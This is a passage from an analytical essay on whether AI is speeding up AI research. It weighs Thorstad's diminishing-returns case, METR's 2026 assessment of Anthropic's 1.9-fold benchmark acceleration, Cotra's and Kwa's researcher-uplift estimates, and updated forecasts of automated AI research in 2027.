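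AI Impacts would not list that thirtyfold gain as a discontinuity, because it is only about five doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the old rate. To get ten years ahead of a trend that doubles every six months, software would have to improve about a millionfold beyond what the trend predicts. So the three-step argument could be correct to conclude that no single advance will be worth many decades of progress, even if everyone involved remembers the year as an explosion.

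### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion assume far too much growth. He disputes the claim that sustained acceleration will leave AI several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

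Much of Thorstad's case concerns β. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry made up for an eighteenfold fall in research productivity with vastly more labor and money. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself.

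He is probably right about that last point, but the chip figures support his conclusion less than they seem to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings. Offsetting the fall in productivity took an eighteenfold rise in effort, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the chips, so r was about 5. Forethought cites a similar estimate for graphics chips. With r = 5 and λ = 1, each doubling in Yudkowsky's example would take 57 percent as long as the last instead of half as long, and the total would rise from 36 months to about 42. Research can get much harder and still speed up if the supply of researchers grows fast enough.

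Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This would explain why decades of computer-aided design never led to explosive progress in chips, and it fits Narayanan's observation that companies still need engineers. But the argument also implies that the effect of automation could grow sharply near the end, when AI takes over the last tasks that people were doing, which is a problem for anyone who expects a smooth build-up.

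He also doubts that better software means proportionally better researchers. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If R rises more slowly than A, for example as the square root of A, then even r = 2 produces no acceleration. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a reply to critics such as Thorstad, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A reader objected that a company staffed by copies of one system would share all its blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary star researcher, Ava. A laboratory that could duplicate her would get another researcher as good each time, whereas one that hires from a limited pool has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates. The reader accepted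 this for a few copies but not for a whole company of them.

Physical limits will eventually end any acceleration, as Forethought and Thorstad agree. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, but they write that nobody knows where the flattening will begin. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A short burst of acceleration could still take AI far above its trend, even though it would fall short of his opponents' grandest predictions.

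### What carries over

In the model's terms, R mostly did not depend on A for the technologies in AI Impacts' list, so the count of jumps among them is a poor guide to what happens when R does depend on A. The count remains a reasonable guide as long as people do the part of the research that limits its pace.

The evidence on β, the rate at which research gets harder, carries over much better. Once researchers have found an easy way to improve training, AI can't discover it again, so the past rate is relevant whether humans or AI do the next round of research. The evidence can also rule out some models. As Yudkowsky pointed out, if chips got harder to improve so quickly that even very fast minds would make no progress, human engineers should have stalled long ago.

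Estimates of λ are less secure, because they come from human teams whose members have different training and ideas, and λ may change when the researchers are copies of a single system. The Lucas critique therefore also applies to the model that was meant to answer it. The historical data are least helpful for the case that matters most for a software-only explosion, in which computing power is fixed, because computing power grew throughout the period they cover.

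## What measurements of AI research since 2025 show

Yudkowsky, Hanson and AI Impacts made their main arguments before AI could do enough AI research to measure. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had released figures on how AI affects their own work, and Anthropic had let outsiders look through its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The outside reviewers came from METR, the evaluation group that estimated that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they reviewed internal scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

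The main public evidence is a benchmark index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

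When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which is arguably the better number for forecasting AI in general. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's earlier progress had been comparatively slow, which could make its recent pace look more impressive. Anthropic may also have tuned its models too closely to the benchmarks.

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprising if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

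Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR also never tried the unreleased models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Full publication might not have settled the matter, since METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

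Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The agreement only modestly supports the figure of two, because both estimates come from one company's data.

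### What caused the speedup

A faster pace is evidence of recursive self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute (the computing power used to train a model) faster than before. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. Anthropic had likewise credited human researchers with the advances it could identify behind Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026. Perhaps people started the acceleration and AI now sustains it.

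The blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR with a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts running since that year. Anthropic's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. These models learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and they seem to be why OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI also found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

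This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 once other developers are included. METR saw Anthropic's data on this kind of training, so it was well placed to notice such a cause, but because of the redactions, readers cannot tell how it weighed the possibility. If the cause is a late benefit from reasoning models, Anthropic's pace should stay at about twice the old one, but if it is help from ever better AI researchers, the pace could rise further.

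It is also unclear how much of the change is a jump and how much is a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. With so few models on the graph and such wide error bars, a reader could reasonably prefer either version, though the trend gets steeper in both.

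### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of a human researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated it in three steps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

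1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Training compute is still growing at about its old rate, so better algorithms must account for the whole speedup. If each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
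2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are equally important, which makes the rate of improvement in algorithms proportional to the square root of labor. Two to three times the improvement then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing only at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks, the uplift may need to be about ten.

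Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less than this speedup.

The estimate is very sensitive to the number it starts from. Here are the first two steps applied to METR's whole range, assuming that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally:

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Researcher uplift, before step 3 |
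|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The benchmark data are therefore compatible with either a small or an enormous uplift. All of these figures also depend on the assumption that AI caused the entire speedup.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, had approached the question from the other end in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa wanted to know what this implied about research, and began with the formula

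uplift = M^β,

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers used to spend on coding (a different quantity from the β of the previous section). If they spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The estimated uplift depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about results. If other work were a serious bottleneck, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in output would mean that AI had made coding itself more than 20 times as fast. The time saved would still give them an uplift of about 2.75. Allowing for AI to help less with the most important code brings the figure down to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

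The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if researchers now produce a lot of code of little value. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4 and the uplift to around two.

An uplift of 2.5 in the spring and one of ten in the autumn are less contradictory than they look, because Kwa was measuring the effect of coding agents alone, several months earlier. Kwa also cited a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5, while Cotra's second step would give four. Most of the remaining gap comes from Cotra's first step, which requires the pace of algorithmic progress to more than double, and from the third step's allowance for ideas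 getting harder to find.

Still, the tenfold figure is high. Under Kwa's simplest formula, coding agents alone would have to raise code output a hundredfold to produce it. If code output were still only eight times the old level, the rest of a researcher's work would have to go about twelve times as fast. Yet METR found that AI systems had not independently carried out any major, high-impact task in model training. That finding and the tenfold figure could both be true if people direct the work and AI does nearly all of it, but the finding makes the figure harder to accept without seeing the redacted evidence.

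Cotra notes that it agrees well with informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who put their own uplift as high as 12. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much deliberation. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People are also poor judges of their own uplift. In METR's experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The experiment used AI from early 2025, and the programmers had little practice with it.

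Estimates from outside Anthropic were much lower in the spring. Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. When Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in productivity, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described the figure as surprising enough to justify radically shorter AI timelines if true.

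### What AI can do in a research laboratory

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that AI agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing complex code for inference (running a finished model for its users). OpenAI warned in an earlier report that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress behind its measures of agent activity.

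OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that agents in the company's research organization worked fewer total hours than people until June. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 workdays for each human workday. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but this increase is hard to interpret because they had more computing power.

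Success rates could understate progress, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents and choose harder ones as the agents improve. The rates could also overstate progress if researchers have learned which tasks not to give them.

An experiment with fixed tasks avoids this problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. On each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, a person or a model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

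In April, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its engineering more than its research judgment. *TasteVal* suggests that judgment may not stay a bottleneck for long. It also matters to whether a shortage of computing power would hold back a software explosion. A laboratory that needs less than half as much computing power for each result has in effect more than doubled its supply. That alone would speed up work on algorithms by about half under Cotra's square-root rule. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the recruited experts may not have been as good as the best people at the leading companies.

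### Applying AI Impacts' yardstick

Nothing at Anthropic comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts a company 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, so it would need about eleven such years to get ten years ahead. That lead would come from a change in growth rate, without any discontinuity.

Individual models don't qualify as discontinuities either. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the AECI. That trend had been rising 13.6 points a year, so the jump equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equal about four months of progress, and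 less after subtracting the time since the previous record.

So far, the record supports the conclusion of the three-step argument. But the threshold is very high in a field that moves this fast. At 14 points a year, a single model would have to gain 140 points at once to meet it. The best models gained only about 28 points in the two years to September 2026, and during much of that period Claude was taking over most of the programming at Anthropic. If all of that progress had arrived overnight, it would have counted as a two-year jump, well below the threshold. The test is therefore a poor guide to whether AI could take people by surprise.

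The index may also make progress look smoother than it is. As dprkay points out, people build new benchmarks in response to new models, and developers then train models with those benchmarks in mind, which could push the scores toward a straight line.

### Whether one company is pulling away

Fable 5.2's lead lasted about a week. On November 17, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. nostalgebraist describes a longer period in which OpenAI overtook its rivals after 2024 and Anthropic caught up after 2025. This looks much more like Hanson's picture, in which competitors stay close together, than like Yudkowsky's, in which one project might suddenly leave the others behind.

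Public scores cover only the models that companies choose to release, though. METR dated Anthropic's models by when most employees could use them, because a model can help with research well before customers hear of it. If one company had a much stronger model in private, we could learn little from the tie in public scores. Hanson argued that such secrets rarely last, but Anthropic redacted evidence for fear of helping its competitors, so it evidently thinks it has some secrets worth keeping.

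A short lead could also matter more if progress sped up. At the recent pace of the ECI, a one-month lead equals a little over one point. At ten times that pace, it would equal about 12 points, more than twice the margin by which Fable 5.2 set its record. Close competition today is therefore weaker evidence about a period of very fast progress than about next year at the current pace.

### Whether the speedup will compound

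METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The one-year estimate of 1.9 is still not enough to tell whether the speedup will compound, meaning that the pace will keep rising. That depends on the returns parameter r, which can't be inferred from a single change of pace.

There are hints both for and against compounding. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was moving about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently, as would happen if compounding were beginning. But part of the gain may come from spending that can't grow at this rate for long. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted also named hiring as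 a major reason for the faster pace.

On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's best models now gain between 27 and 29 AECI points a year. Another year of data would help show whether the speedup is compounding. A gain of 40 or 50 points that year would be strong evidence that it is, while a gain similar to today's would mean only that the speedup had lasted.

The index covers tasks with answers that someone can check, and METR warned that it may not reflect progress on broader, less-defined work. An AI could keep improving at checkable tasks while people still decided what the laboratory should work on. *TasteVal* is one attempt to test less-defined work, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

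Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

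The forecasters' main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so their forecast shouldn't count as evidence separate from Anthropic's data. Their update was reasonable, since Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. But their dates assume the speedup will keep growing. A forecaster who thinks 1.4 is a better estimate of the current speedup, or that Anthropic is getting a late benefit from reasoning models, has much less reason to expect fully automated research in 2027.
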